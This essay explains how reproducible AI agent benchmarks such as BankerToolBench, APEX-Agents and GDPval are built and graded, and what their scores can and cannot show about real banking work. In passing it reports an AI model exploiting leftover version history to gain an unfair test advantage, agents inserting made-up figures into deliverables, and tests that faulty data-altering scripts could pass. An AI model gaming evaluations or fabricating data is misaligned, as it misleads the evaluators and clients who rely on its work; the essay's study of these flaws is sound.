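# Reproducible AI agent benchmarks and real professional work: what standardised data and missing institutional support leave out

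## What is a reproducible agent benchmark, and what does it have to hold fixed?

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as files, code and search. An agent benchmark is a set of tasks and a method of scoring the results. It is reproducible if anyone can rerun the same tasks, with the same data and grading rules, on another agent. Developers and researchers use benchmarks to compare agents and track progress from one model to the next. Since 2025 several benchmarks have drawn their tasks from the work of bankers, lawyers, consultants and other professionals, and their scores now serve as evidence about how much of that work agents could take over. One of them, *BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026), covers the work of junior investment bankers.

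Professionals work inside organisations that give them house templates, archives of earlier projects, colleagues to ask and confidential information about clients. A reproducible benchmark leaves most of this out, partly because of the conditions that make a test repeatable and partly for legal or financial reasons.

### From request to score

A model alone only produces output, usually text. The software around it, called the harness, shows the model the request and the available tools, carries out the actions the model proposes and returns the results, repeating this until the model finishes. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of the field by Xu, Du and colleagues, treats the model and harness together as the agent. The task, the workspace of files and applications, the outcome and the check on that outcome are outside the agent.

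A short task from *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of banking, consulting and legal work, shows how these parts fit together. The agent must calculate the price-to-earnings ratio of the consumer-health company Kenvue (ticker KVUE) to two decimal places, using the share price from a valuation spreadsheet and the earnings per share from a dated set of annual accounts. The model might begin by issuing a command to list the files in the workspace. The harness runs the command and returns the list. The model then issues commands to open the spreadsheet and the accounts, finds the price and the earnings, and divides the first by the second. With invented figures of $21.00 and $0.80, the ratio is 26.25. The agent sends this number as its reply, and the attempt ends.

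Grading follows a rubric, a list of pass-or-fail criteria. For a request like this one, the rubric might need only one criterion, that the reply gives the correct ratio. Experts wrote between one and ten criteria for each task in APEX-Agents, about four on average. A second AI model, the judge, checks one criterion at a time. It receives the request, the reply and a log of any changes to files, but not the steps that led to the reply, and returns "met" or "not met". The agent passes only if it meets every criterion. Vidgen and colleagues ran each agent eight times on each of the 480 tasks. If an agent passes task *t* in *c* of its eight runs, its result for that task is *c*/8. The headline score, Pass@1, is the mean of these results over all tasks. It estimates how likely the agent is to pass a randomly chosen task in one attempt.

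*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes code-based and human graders as well as model graders. Code could compare the ratio with a stored answer. It is fast and cheap and returns the same result every time, but it may reject a correct answer in an unexpected form. A model grader handles free text better, but its results vary more. Human experts set the standard for both, but they are slow and expensive. Any grader has to check the actual outcome. If an agent reports that it has booked a flight, for example, the grader has to check whether the reservation exists in the database.

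### Why comparison needs repeatable conditions

*"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of two models that score 62 and 58 on the same benchmark to show how little the scores mean on their own. If both models ran in the same harness with the same tools, data and budget, the four-point gap is evidence about the models. If each ran in a harness tuned for it, the scores compare two complete systems. If one of them met a website that had changed in the meantime, the gap may have little to do with the models or the systems. The paper compares a benchmark to a wind tunnel, where engineers test two wings in the same airflow so that they can compare them. The measurements hold for that airflow but may not hold in conditions that nobody tested.

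These effects can be large. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re kept the model the same on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, and changed only the harness. Accuracy fell by up to 29.9 percentage points. A larger budget per task closed the gap, so the cause was a lack of time, not ability.

Agents' results vary from run to run even when everything is held constant. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on a set of software-repair tasks and found that a single-run score could differ by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. A reported gain of two or three points may therefore be noise. Reproducibility in this field requires the same conditions and a known spread of results, but not identical output.

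### The six requirements

The table sets out what a benchmark has to hold fixed if outsiders are to rerun it, and what each condition costs in realism.

| Requirement | What it makes possible | What it shuts out | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen data snapshot | Correct answers stay correct; agents tested months apart see the same facts | Figures that change during the work; noticing that a source is out of date | Repeatability |
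| No live internet | No agent has better search results than another, or finds the published solution | Open-ended research; outside services | Repeatability |
| Material that may lawfully be released | Anyone can inspect and rerun the tasks | Client files, internal archives, licensed data and software | Law and confidentiality |
| Self-contained request | Every agent starts with the same information | Working out what the requester wants; asking a colleague | Repeatability, cost |
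| Resettable environment | One attempt cannot affect the next | Familiarity built up over months; lasting consequences | Repeatability |
| Consistent grader | Scores from different dates are comparable; thousands of attempts are affordable | Qualities on which experts disagree; the client's reaction | Repeatability, cost |

A reproducible benchmark has to freeze its data, because tasks that depend on live sources go out of date quickly. *WebForge* (2026) cites a check of Mind2Web, a collection of tasks on real websites, in which 12% of the sampled tasks had expired within a year. How to freeze a source depends on the kind of tool that reads it, and *Reproducible Evaluation as the Substrate for Safe Prompt Compression in Production Agents* (2026) describes three methods. For settled records, the tester sets the clock to the date of the test. For values that are true only at the moment they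 are read, the tester stores the response and replays it. For tools that write data, the tester sets up a known starting state and reads back what the agent changed. A request outside the prepared range still reaches live data, and the resulting error looks like an ordinary wrong answer. BankerToolBench ties each task to a past date and exposes only the information available by then, so an agent never has to redo a valuation because a company has just published new results.

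APEX-Agents turns off web search to keep its results reproducible. *DynSTEER* (2026) uses local tools because outside services break down, change their formats and limit the number of requests. Web search can also leak answers. In tests built from old software bugs, it can lead straight to the published fix, and *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) reports that none of the benchmarks it surveyed blocked access at the network level. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) considers a total ban wrong where looking things up is part of the job. It recommends a list of approved sites for closed tasks, and dated tasks with a log of every source for the open web. Another option is to have every agent search the same fixed collection of documents, which still tests the skill of finding things without relying on a changing web.

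A benchmark can be repeatable without being published. A bank could test agents on its own deal files many times under identical conditions, but outsiders could not check the result or run another agent on the same files. A benchmark that outsiders can use needs material that can be released. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of tasks from 44 occupations, excludes work that requires personally identifiable information or proprietary software. Its public tasks also omit details that could identify the experts who wrote them. Of the 33 project settings in APEX-Agents, 22 involve only invented entities and nine place real companies in invented situations.

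A reproducible agent benchmark needs self-contained requests. Anthropic's guide recommends tasks on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict, with descriptions that make clear everything the grader checks. GDPval puts the full context into the prompt, but acknowledges that finding the context often takes effort in real life. In its own experiment with less context, performance fell. The need for self-contained requests also determines how a benchmark handles an agent's questions. No user is available in the tests of *Fara-1.5* (2026), a web-browsing agent, so the harness answers each question with a fixed reply that tells the agent to continue without making things up. Some benchmarks use a second model to play the user. *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces* (2026) describes customer-service tasks in which a simulated user supplies private information. This restores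 some of the exchange, but only with the kind of user the designers had in mind.

A benchmark has to **reset its environment** before each attempt, because leftovers from one attempt can affect the next. Anthropic found that Claude gained an unfair advantage on some internal tests by reading the version history from earlier attempts. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports a worse case, in which a benchmark of graphics-chip code left the correct answers in the chip's memory, where agents could read them.

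The usual protection is a container, an isolated package of files, programs and settings that a computer can start afresh each time. Many recent benchmarks, including BankerToolBench, use Harbor, a framework from the team behind Terminal-Bench. A Harbor task is a folder with an instruction, a definition of the environment and a test script. For each attempt, Harbor starts a new container, lets the agent work in it and then runs the script, which writes a numerical reward to a file. A separate setting, described in Harbor's *Network Policy*, gives the agent full internet access, none, or access to an approved list of hosts. Task, harness and model are separate components, so a tester can change one without changing the others. The tester still has to distinguish harness breakdowns from agent failures. *TerminalWorld* (2026) counts an attempt as an error, not an agent failure, if the harness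 breaks before the agent can begin.

A fresh container also means that the agent starts each task with no experience of the workplace. Harbor supports multi-step tasks in which later steps build on earlier ones, but these provide much less continuity than working in the same office for a year.

A reproducible benchmark needs a consistent grader, but a consistent grader can still be wrong. The customer-service tasks with the simulated user are graded by comparing the final database with a stored correct version, so an agent that makes the right decision but records it in a nonstandard form fails every time. The opposite error occurred in τ-bench, another customer-service benchmark. Zhu, Jin and colleagues found that an agent that returned nothing succeeded on 38% of its airline tasks, because some requests were meant to be impossible.

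Grading is easiest to keep consistent when the criteria are narrow. The judge in APEX-Agents agreed with human experts on 98.5% of 747 verdicts, and the accuracy of BankerToolBench's judge varied by only 0.4 percentage points between reruns. GDPval asks experts the broader question of which of two pieces of work is better. The experts agreed with one another only 71% of the time, and the automatic grader agreed with them 66% of the time. This difference puts pressure on designers to ask for work that is easy to mark. In APEX-Agents, 422 of the 480 tasks call for a written message and only 58 for a file.

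Grading errors seem to affect rankings less than absolute scores. Buchanan and colleagues found defects in 28 of Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks. After the repairs, scores rose by up to 12 points, but the order of the 19 agents hardly changed. Such defects matter less for comparing agents than for judging whether an agent is good enough.

### Repeatability, law and cost

GDPval lists tacit knowledge, personal data, proprietary software and communication between people together as out of scope. These are difficult to include for different reasons, and the possible remedies also differ.

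Live search and conversation are hard to repeat because websites change and a colleague does not answer the same question in the same words twice. Recording or simulating them can help. Client files would be easy to freeze in a container, but a bank may not hand them out, and better test software cannot change that. Benchmark designers need either consent to use the files or an invented substitute.

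Time and money affect nearly everything else in a benchmark. Building BankerToolBench took 172 bankers more than 5,700 hours, and a single expert comparison in GDPval took over an hour. Smaller expenses matter too. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) ran APEX-Agents with an early June 2026 version of the benchmark's tools, which avoided a paid financial-data service added in a later version. Partly for that reason, its scores are not directly comparable with those on the public leaderboard. Testers with a larger budget could have included the service, so its omission is little evidence of a limit on what a benchmark can contain in principle.

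### How designers build tasks

Xu and colleagues distinguish four ways of constructing tasks, which preserve different parts of the original work.

Expert design starts from the knowledge a job requires. Specialists write questions and reference answers, as in FinQA, which tests calculations on company reports. They can set the difficulty precisely, but the questions leave out most of the context in which they would come up at work.

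Other benchmarks turn real requests, and the real files they concern, into tasks. SWE-bench takes bug reports and the related code from the software platform GitHub, and SpreadsheetBench takes workbook problems from user forums. Coverage depends on the source, and these two draw on what people chose to post in public, which favours work that was never confidential.

In interactive environments, an agent acts on working software, so it can do damage as well as succeed. WebArena runs web applications and OSWorld runs a desktop computer, and both check the state of the system when the agent has finished. They can only include tasks for which the designers can build the software and verify its state.

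Professional workspaces keep the most of real work, with a request phrased as a superior might phrase it, a folder of mixed documents and a finished product as the goal. They also take the most effort to build and grade. For APEX-Agents, teams of experts simulated a project for five to ten days, taking roles such as partner and analyst, with one of them as the customer. They sent emails, did research and produced the deliverables, and the files they made became the basis for other tasks. An agent in such a workspace can read the team's messages to one another but can't ask the team questions.

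## What does BankerToolBench give an agent, and what does a working banker have besides?

BankerToolBench is a professional workspace of the kind described above, with requests from senior bankers. Handshake AI, which recruited bankers through its own talent network, published it in April 2026. Investment banks advise companies on mergers and help them raise money. Their junior staff, the analysts and associates, build the spreadsheets and slides behind that advice. Lau and colleagues wanted to know how well agents could do this analytical work from request to final file.

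### Who wrote the tasks, and what they cover

The benchmark has 100 tasks. Its makers worked with 502 bankers, of whom 172 wrote, reviewed or graded tasks, 322 answered surveys and eight gave hour-long interviews. In one survey, 193 current and former bankers reported how often each type of work came up and how long it took. The makers used the answers to set a target share of tasks for each type, so that the mix would resemble a junior banker's workload. Contributors then recreated jobs they had done at their own banks and completed them with the benchmark's tools. The tasks took bankers five hours on average and up to 21.

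BankerToolBench gives little weight to the part of a banker's job that involves dealing with other people. Financial modelling, valuation and client materials make up 94 of its 100 tasks. Lau and colleagues also list tracking buyers' questions, coordinating outside advisers and handling internal email as junior bankers' work, but only two tasks fall under process and timeline management. One reason is that they concentrated on the work for which bankers most wanted AI tools, chiefly deals and pitches.

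### The agent's materials

The agent starts in a folder with at least one Excel workbook and, in about a quarter of the tasks, PDF documents. It can write and run code and has the usual software for editing spreadsheets, slides and text. It also has three data tools:

- a market data platform, similar to the commercial services FactSet and Capital IQ, with share prices, analysts' estimates and standardised accounts for about 690 listed US companies
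- a connection to EDGAR, the public database of company filings at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC)
- a source of company profile information such as logos.

The historical cut-off date applies to the tools and the files alike, and the instructions forbid the agent to search the internet.

The instructions call the market data platform a "Virtual Data Room". In a live deal, a virtual data room is a collection of documents, many of them confidential, that a company opens to possible buyers. It might hold contracts, internal forecasts and details of major customers. The benchmark's tool instead holds information about listed companies that a bank could get from a commercial data service.

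Lau and colleagues kept the problems found in real public data, including late reports, gaps and profit figures that companies adjust in different ways. But task authors added files when the tools lacked something, and reviewers checked that the materials were sufficient to complete the task, which nobody does for a banker on a live deal.

### A merger model, step by step

In one published example, the agent plays an analyst whose managing director wants to pitch a merger to the defence company Raytheon, which would buy General Dynamics, another defence company. The analyst has to build an accretion-dilution model, a spreadsheet that shows whether the deal would raise (accretion) or lower (dilution) Raytheon's earnings per share, which is its profit divided by its number of shares.

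The request supplies most of the assumptions. Raytheon pays 20% more than General Dynamics' share price on a day in December 2025. It pays 60% of the price in new shares and 40% in cash, and borrows nearly all of the cash. The analyst first makes a table of sources and uses, which must show that the money raised equals the money spent. The analyst then combines the two companies' balance sheets and raises the book value of General Dynamics' property and intangible assets by 20%. This increases depreciation and amortisation, the yearly charges that spread an asset's cost over its useful life. The analyst also estimates the cost synergies, the savings from running two companies as one, at 10% of their combined selling and administrative costs.

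In the solution written by a human banker, the two companies earn $10,806.0 million together before any effects of the deal. Interest on the new debt costs $2,088.7 million, lost interest on cash $43.7 million, extra depreciation and amortisation $90.0 million and financing fees $75.4 million. Synergies add $859.9 million and a lower tax bill adds $199.0 million. After the deal, Raytheon has 1,722.2 million shares, so its earnings per share are:

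(10,806.0 − 2,088.7 − 43.7 − 90.0 − 75.4 + 859.9 + 199.0) / 1,722.2 = $5.56

Raytheon alone earns $4.85 per share, so the deal is accretive by 14.5%.

An agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.4 arrived at $5.66 and 15.2%, close to the banker's answer, but its workbook scored only 54 out of 100. Its balance sheet for Raytheon did not balance because the agent had left out $1,802 million of minority interest, the part of Raytheon's subsidiaries that belongs to outside owners. The agent had also typed in a net income figure where the rubric required a formula. Bankers use these workbooks to see what happens when an assumption changes, and typed-in results do not update. In another merger task, the GPT-5.4 agent delivered a workbook of fixed numbers, which scored 22.

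The unusually detailed request for the Raytheon model lists the sections in order, specifies one blank row between them and gives the wording of the header. Lau and colleagues added a context section to their prompts because agents knew too little about the conventions of the industry and of particular firms. This section covers details such as file type, formatting and which sources to use, and gives slightly more than a junior banker would normally receive. The prompt therefore provides some of the guidance that a banker would get from a house template or a helpful colleague. Further guidance of this kind raised scores again in a separate experiment.

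### How a deliverable becomes a score

Each rubric has 150 criteria on average. They cover technical correctness, presentation, instruction following, transparency about sources and assumptions, consistency between files, and the disclosure of risks. A criterion has a weight of 1 if it is nice to have, 3 if minor, 5 if major and 10 if critical. The score for task *t* is the weighted share of criteria that the deliverable meets:

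Score*ₜ* = 100 × Σ*wᵢpᵢ* / Σ*wᵢ*

Here *wᵢ* is the weight of criterion *i*, and *pᵢ* is 1 if the deliverable meets that criterion and 0 otherwise. The overall score is the mean over all tasks.

With so many criteria, a single serious error has little effect on the score. If a rubric has 150 criteria with an average weight of 5, the weights add up to 750, and failing one critical criterion lowers the score by 1.3 points out of 100, so a deliverable can score above 95 and still be unfit to send to a client.

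The judge, Gandalf, is itself an agent that opens the finished files in their original formats, inspects formulas and runs its own checks. The judge used for APEX-Agents first converts files to text, which turns formulas into plain values, so it could not have detected the typed-in net income. Gandalf also receives a written guide to banking conventions, which the agents it grades do not get.

Lau and colleagues compared Gandalf with bankers on 1,356 criteria from 13 tasks. Gandalf matched the bankers' agreed verdict 88.2% of the time, while two bankers working independently matched each other 84.6% of the time. It erred towards leniency, passing 18.6% of the criteria that the bankers had failed and failing just under 7% of those they had passed. For instruction following, it passed nearly 40% of the criteria that the bankers had failed.

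In *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, a follow-up from Handshake AI, Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026) retested the judge on 24 tasks and 2,464 criteria from a revised version of the benchmark. This time two bankers agreed on 92.1% of the criteria. Deliverables met 66.3% of them, so a judge that passed everything would have been right about two-thirds of the time. The researchers therefore scored each judge on detecting failures. They used F1, which combines the share of failures found with the share of "fail" verdicts that were correct, and is 1 for a perfect judge. Gandalf scored 0.864, and the strongest existing judge scored 0.852 at five times the cost.

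### The April 2026 results

Lau and colleagues ran nine models three times on each task in the same harness. GPT-5.4 had the highest average score, 58.1, which they describe as failing nearly half of the rubric criteria. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 53.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 29.4.

GPT-5.4, the winner, scored much lower on three stricter measures. Only 2% of its deliverables met every critical criterion, and 16% counted as "acceptable". Bankers who looked at the deliverables without using the rubrics rated none of them ready to send as is.

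Twenty-one bankers made 172 assessments of work by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on a five-point scale from "unusable" to "sendable as-is". No deliverable received the top rating. The researchers then chose a score of 80 as the threshold because it best predicted whether a banker would say that a deliverable needed light edits at most. Deliverables that scored above 80 were 3.35 times as likely to get such a rating as those that scored below it. On average, 16% of GPT-5.4's deliverables scored above 80 in a single attempt, and on 13% of tasks the model did so in all three attempts.

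An "acceptable" deliverable is therefore a draft that a banker could probably fix quickly, but it may still contain a critical error. Even if every deliverable that met all the critical criteria also scored above 80, about seven in eight of the "acceptable" ones would have failed at least one critical criterion. The cutoff is also approximate, because the researchers chose it using the same ratings with which they assessed it, and the bankers often disagreed about which deliverables deserved a good rating. The finding that no deliverable could be sent as is doesn't depend on this cutoff, but that is a high standard, and it doesn't show how useful a rough draft would be.

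The researchers also looked for the first clear mistake in each of GPT-5.4's failed runs. In 41% of cases it was a faulty formula or code, and in 27% it was a reasoning error, such as adding cost savings to revenue. In 18% the agent gave up looking for data too early, and in 13% it made data up. Templates might have prevented some of the faulty formulas, but many of these errors have little to do with missing colleagues or archives.

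The invented data is a less clear case. One agent needed trial results for a drug from ASLAN Pharmaceuticals, found no filings by the company and put made-up figures on the slide. A junior banker could have asked a colleague where to look. But the agent needed no help to leave the cells blank and explain why.

### Newer models

The April results are for models that are now several generations old. MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, tested its later M3 model on BankerToolBench, but it used different harnesses and its own M2.7 model as the judge, so its results are not directly comparable with those from April.

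The benchmark's revision also makes scores harder to compare. Bankers found 66.3% of criteria met in the deliverables that Dücker and colleagues used, which came from Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open model GLM-5. In April these two models had scored 29.4 and 46.8. The higher figure is not evidence that the agents had improved, because the researchers selected one run per task, used revised rubrics and counted every criterion equally.

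Related benchmarks give better evidence of progress. Mercor, the company behind APEX-Agents, ranks models on that benchmark's banking tasks in *Best AI models for investment banking analyst agents*. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash completed 71.3% of the tasks, compared with 11.9% for the older Gemini 3.5 Flash. In Vals AI's *Excel Modeling Benchmark* (2026), which tests agents on building financial models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the top score on October 20, at 76.67%.

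Progress is less even on the second version of Finance Agent, a benchmark of financial research questions. Vals AI reports that the leading models scored above 70% in categories such as earnings analysis and market analysis, but none exceeded 34.52% in financial modelling. The strongest model answered about half the questions perfectly.

Current agents would very probably score above 58.1 if someone repeated the April test under the same conditions. It is harder to say how many of their deliverables a banker would now send without changes, because none of these newer scores measures that.

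### What the banker has besides

Lau and colleagues list several ways in which the benchmark simplifies the job. Hua, Na and colleagues (2026) explain in *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* that such differences matter because an activity becomes a different job when the materials, tools or roles change. In their example, someone who writes a grant review from a prepared file does different work from someone who has to find the evidence in an archive, because another person has already chosen the relevant material for the file. An agent in BankerToolBench usually works from a prepared file.

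The first simplification is that the tasks rely mainly on standardised sources, whereas information in live deals is often messy, incomplete and contradictory. A banker working for the seller of a company, for example, may receive a management forecast that conflicts with the published accounts. But the banker has more ways than the agent to resolve the conflict, such as asking the company's finance team which figures to use.

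The agent also has no internal templates or archives of earlier deals. An analyst asked for a merger model would usually open the bank's standard workbook or the model from a similar deal, with the links and checks already in place. The agent in the Raytheon task had to build everything from the written instructions. In another task, a criterion required slides in the blue colours of the bank's house style, but the agent used Netflix red. A slide template would have set the colours.

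The agent also has no colleagues. The Raytheon request describes its figures as initial assumptions for a first draft, but the agent's first draft is its final submission. In a bank, the vice president would read it, notice that the balance sheet did not balance and send it back, perhaps with a different purchase price. Bankers work in teams and go through several rounds of comments while the requirements change. The agent does not have to cope with changing instructions, but it also cannot correct its work after a review. The human solutions did benefit from review, since at least four bankers worked on each task and its author revised the material until the reviewers accepted it.

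The benchmark centres on the United States, while a banker in Frankfurt or Tokyo works with different filings, accounting rules and takeover laws. It also excludes personal data and confidential information about deals. This exclusion makes little difference to the Raytheon model, because banks prepare such pitches largely from public information before a client has hired them. It matters much more for a confidential information memorandum, which describes a company to possible buyers and depends on facts that only the company can supply. The benchmark has one such task. In November 2026, Handshake AI built a simulated bank to try to restore some of the working environment that the benchmark leaves out.

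### The same omissions in other benchmarks

GDPval is much broader. According to *DAYJOB* (2026), a later benchmark of long professional tasks, GDPval's 1,320 tasks cover the nine sectors that contribute most to US economic output. OpenAI released 220 of them. Experts compare the model's work with a human professional's without knowing which is which. They considered 89% of the released tasks well specified, which helps with grading, but the share is probably lower for the requests most workers receive. Hua and colleagues examine a grant-management task that ends when the agent produces the document, so it does not test the approval and filing that would follow in an office.

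The table compares what the benchmarks supply and leave out. The working times are averages reported by Lau and colleagues, and cover only finance tasks in GDPval and banking tasks in APEX-Agents.

| Benchmark | What the agent receives | What it produces | Human time | What is left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankerToolBench | Request with added context, selected files, market data, US filings | Spreadsheets, slides and documents, often several together | 5 hours | Templates, deal archives, colleagues, confidential information |
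| GDPval | Request with its full context | A finished piece of work | 7 hours | Tacit knowledge, personal data, proprietary software, communication with others |
| APEX-Agents | Project folder with files and the team's messages | Usually a written reply | 1.4 hours | Colleagues who can answer, web search |
| Finance Agent | Research question, search tool, US filings | A written answer | 16 minutes | Finished files, checks on client readiness, a bank's internal material |

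APEX-Agents comes closest to giving the agent an office archive. However, its tasks are shorter, and only 17% of its banking tasks require a file. BankerToolBench requires a much more complete product but provides less of the surrounding organisation. Lau and colleagues criticise GDPval and APEX-Agents for covering too little of a banker's work. They made a competing benchmark and so have an interest in the comparison, but the differences in output and working time are real. In all four benchmarks, the agent has no colleague to ask when it is unsure what the client wants.

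## When does an omission undermine a conclusion drawn from a score?

Every test simplifies the activity it represents. BankerToolBench omits both a bank's seating plan and its archive of earlier deals, but only the archive is likely to affect how well an agent builds a merger model. Omitting the archive undermines the conclusion that an agent would do equally well, or equally badly, inside a bank, but not the conclusion that one agent built a better model than another from the same public data.

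Samuel Messick, an American psychologist who studied educational tests, argued in 1989 that validity belongs to the interpretation of a test's scores, not to the test itself. Hua and colleagues summarise his view of validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support the interpretations people draw from the scores. The same score can therefore be good evidence for one statement and poor evidence for another. For example, GPT-5.4's 58.1 on BankerToolBench is good evidence that it met more of the rubrics' requirements than the eight other models in the April test, but poor evidence that it could do 58% of an analyst's job.

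### From a score to a decision

The measurement theorist Michael Kane later described the path from a performance to a conclusion as a chain of inferences, each of which needs its own evidence. The chain has four steps:

1. Scoring leads from the finished work to a score.
2. Generalisation leads from the score on these particular tasks to the score the agent would get on all tasks of the same kind, under the same conditions.
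3. Extrapolation leads from performance under test conditions to performance in the real job.
4. Decision leads from the expected performance to an action, such as giving the work to an agent.

BankerToolBench has fairly good evidence for scoring, since its judge agrees with bankers about as often as bankers agree with one another. The evidence for generalisation is mixed. Across the three runs by Lau and colleagues, the standard deviation of an AI model's overall score was only one to two points, and the order of the AI models never changed. But only six of the benchmark's 100 tasks are merger models, so there is very little evidence for a claim about merger models in particular.

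The lack of institutional scaffolding (the templates, archives and guidance that an organisation gives its staff) does the most damage when people extrapolate from a score. If the benchmark's makers added 900 tasks of the same kind, they would know much more precisely how agents perform without a template, but still not how they perform with one. More runs and a better judge would not help either, because every attempt would still lack the template.

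Deciding whether to use an agent requires information that no performance score contains. An agent that succeeds half the time may be worth using if a banker can spot the failures in ten minutes, but not if checking takes as long as doing the work.

### Missing abilities and unrealistic conditions

Construct underrepresentation is a test's failure to cover important parts of the ability it is meant to measure. Lau and colleagues argue that GDPval and APEX-Agents have this fault. To avoid it themselves, they asked the bankers in their survey of tasks to name any types of work missing from the list. This is a sensible check on the range of tasks, but it cannot detect missing working conditions, because merger models count as covered once they are on the list, whether or not the agent has the bank's standard workbook.

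The problem also affects agent benchmarks as a group. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compared 43 benchmarks with the US labour market. A language model matched tasks to occupations, and human checks of a sample largely agreed with it. Most of the tasks were in computing and mathematics, a field with 7.6% of US employment. Management accounted for 1.4% of the tasks and legal work for 0.3%, although most of the work in both fields is digital. Interpersonal skills were also largely absent. An average score across these benchmarks would therefore be a poor guide to office work in general, even if every task were realistic.

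Ecological validity is the degree to which a test's tasks and conditions resemble those of real life. A lack of it does not always matter. An agent in BankerToolBench works in a container instead of on a bank's computer, which is unrealistic but should have little effect on its arithmetic. Hua and colleagues also accept that a simple, artificial test can support rankings or forecasts if researchers have shown that it predicts results in the field concerned. Without such evidence, the case for extrapolating from the test to the job depends on how closely the two resemble each other and on whether the remaining differences affect performance.

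### A record of what a score covers

Hua and colleagues propose that benchmark makers describe each task in four fields. The represented activity is the kind of work the task stands for, chosen from 18 activities such as analysis, inspection and record-keeping. Hua and colleagues derived these activities from O\*NET, a US government database of occupations. The tested setting covers the materials, the tools, the agent's role and where in the workflow the task begins. The required work product is what the agent must leave for the next person or system. The evaluated result is the graded part of that product.

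When the grading does not check a requirement, Hua and colleagues ask where that requirement comes from. If it appears in the task materials or follows from what the benchmark's makers say they measure, the missing check is an evaluation gap, and the makers should add the check or claim less. If it comes only from an analyst's knowledge of the wider workflow, the missing check marks a scope boundary. The score then remains valid for the makers' own claim, but readers cannot apply it to the rest of the workflow.

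In one task from APEX-SWE, a software engineering benchmark from Mercor, the agent must write a script that uploads a local file of user records to a storage service. Six tests check that the script runs and puts a correctly formatted, non-empty file in the right place, but none compares the uploaded records with the originals. Hua and colleagues wrote three faulty scripts. One uploaded five made-up users, another uploaded only the first row, and the third scrambled every email address. All three passed the six tests. When the researchers added a single check against the original file, all three failed and the correct solution still passed.

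They then audited the tests for all 25 public tasks of this type, in which agents connect several services. The tests checked everything in the main product that depended on the source data in 12 tasks, part of it in ten, and none of it in three. An agent could therefore alter source data and still pass 13 of the 25 tasks. In one of these 13, a script that never contacted the ticketing system and uploaded an empty table passed all 14 tests.

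Hua and colleagues judged most tasks in their audit by reading the test code, and ran scripts to confirm the problem in only two. Two authors independently agreed on 21 of the 25 tasks. A third later agreed on all 25, but by then the group had used those same tasks to clarify its definitions. The audit also doesn't estimate how inflated published scores are, because it shows what agents could get away with, not what they did.

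GDPval's grant-management task has two kinds of omission. The later approval and filing are in neither the request nor OpenAI's description of the benchmark, so their absence is a scope boundary. But the request requires the finished risk-assessment tool to work for all types of applicant, and the public rubric does not check this, so that omission is an evaluation gap.

The rule has a weakness: makers can turn some evaluation gaps into scope boundaries by claiming less. That makes their reports more honest but does not help a bank that needs to know about the missing part. The rule is useful for judging whether a benchmark supports its makers' claims, but a buyer has to start from the work it wants done and compare that with all four fields.

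### Three claims about one merger model

The table applies the record to the Raytheon merger model from BankerToolBench.

| Field | Entry for the Raytheon task |
|---|---|
| Represented activity | Analysis: finding out whether a merger would raise earnings per share |
| Tested setting | The role of a junior analyst; detailed instructions and deal assumptions from a vice president; public filings and market data; no template, archive or colleague; the task ends with the first draft |
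| Required work product | A working Excel model with linked formulas, a table of results for 25 combinations of price and payment, and menus for switching the tax treatment, the target's debt and the accounting method |
| Evaluated result | 167 pass-or-fail criteria, including whether the balance sheet balances, whether the funding total is close to the banker's, and whether calculated values are formulas |

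The request also includes the question of which deal structures would be best. If none of the 167 criteria covered it, that would be an evaluation gap. Lau and colleagues state that they did not include rounds of feedback, so the vice president's comments on the draft are outside the benchmark's scope.

If a future agent scored 95 on this task, the score would directly support the weakest claim, that the agent delivered most of what the request asked for. The agent could still have made a serious mistake, and the grading also allows some error. The criterion for the funding total accepts anything within 5% of the banker's $122.6 billion, so GPT-5.4 passed with a total $3.3 billion lower.

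A stronger claim would be that the agent can build the merger models that junior bankers usually build. One task cannot support this, and even six would be a small sample. Lau and colleagues write that their tasks "faithfully represent the distribution" of junior bankers' work. Their surveys are good evidence for the mix of tasks but don't show that the setting is typical. A careful version of the claim would cover first drafts built from public data under detailed instructions, which are a real part of the job.

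The strongest claim would be that a bank could hand its merger models over to the agent. Lau and colleagues call their benchmark a proxy for "delegation readiness", but say only that higher scores *may* indicate progress towards it. The record contains nothing about how the agent would respond to comments, adapt the bank's own workbook or use a client's confidential forecasts. A score of 95 would justify a trial at a bank, but the bank would still need to run that trial before handing over its models.

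The same caution applies to low scores. GPT-5.4 scored 54 on this task partly because of a balance sheet error that a bank's standard workbook would probably have flagged. Lau and colleagues are also extrapolating when they conclude that current systems are not reliable enough for real banking work. Their conclusion may well have been right in April, but the missing template makes it less certain, as the missing confidential data would for an optimistic conclusion.

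### The difference as a sum of effects

The difference between an agent's success rate in live work and its success rate on a benchmark can be written as a sum:

Live success − benchmark success = *D* + *T* + *C* + *K* + *A* + *I*

Each of the first five terms is the change in the success rate, in percentage points, when one condition changes from its benchmark version to its live version and everything else stays the same:

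- *D* is the effect of messier, less complete data.
- *T* is the effect of templates and archives.
- *C* is the effect of colleagues.
- *K* is the effect of duties of confidentiality.
- *A* is the effect of a different standard of acceptance, such as a vice president's approval instead of a rubric score above 80.

The last term, *I*, stands for interactions, the effect of changing all the conditions together beyond their separate effects. For example, an archive of 400 old deals may be of little use to an agent until a colleague points out the three that matter. The equation is true by definition and predicts nothing by itself, but it shows what someone would have to measure and that the effects can partly cancel out. Messy data will usually lower the success rate and templates will usually raise it, so even a long list of omissions is not enough to tell whether a benchmark score is too high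 or too low.

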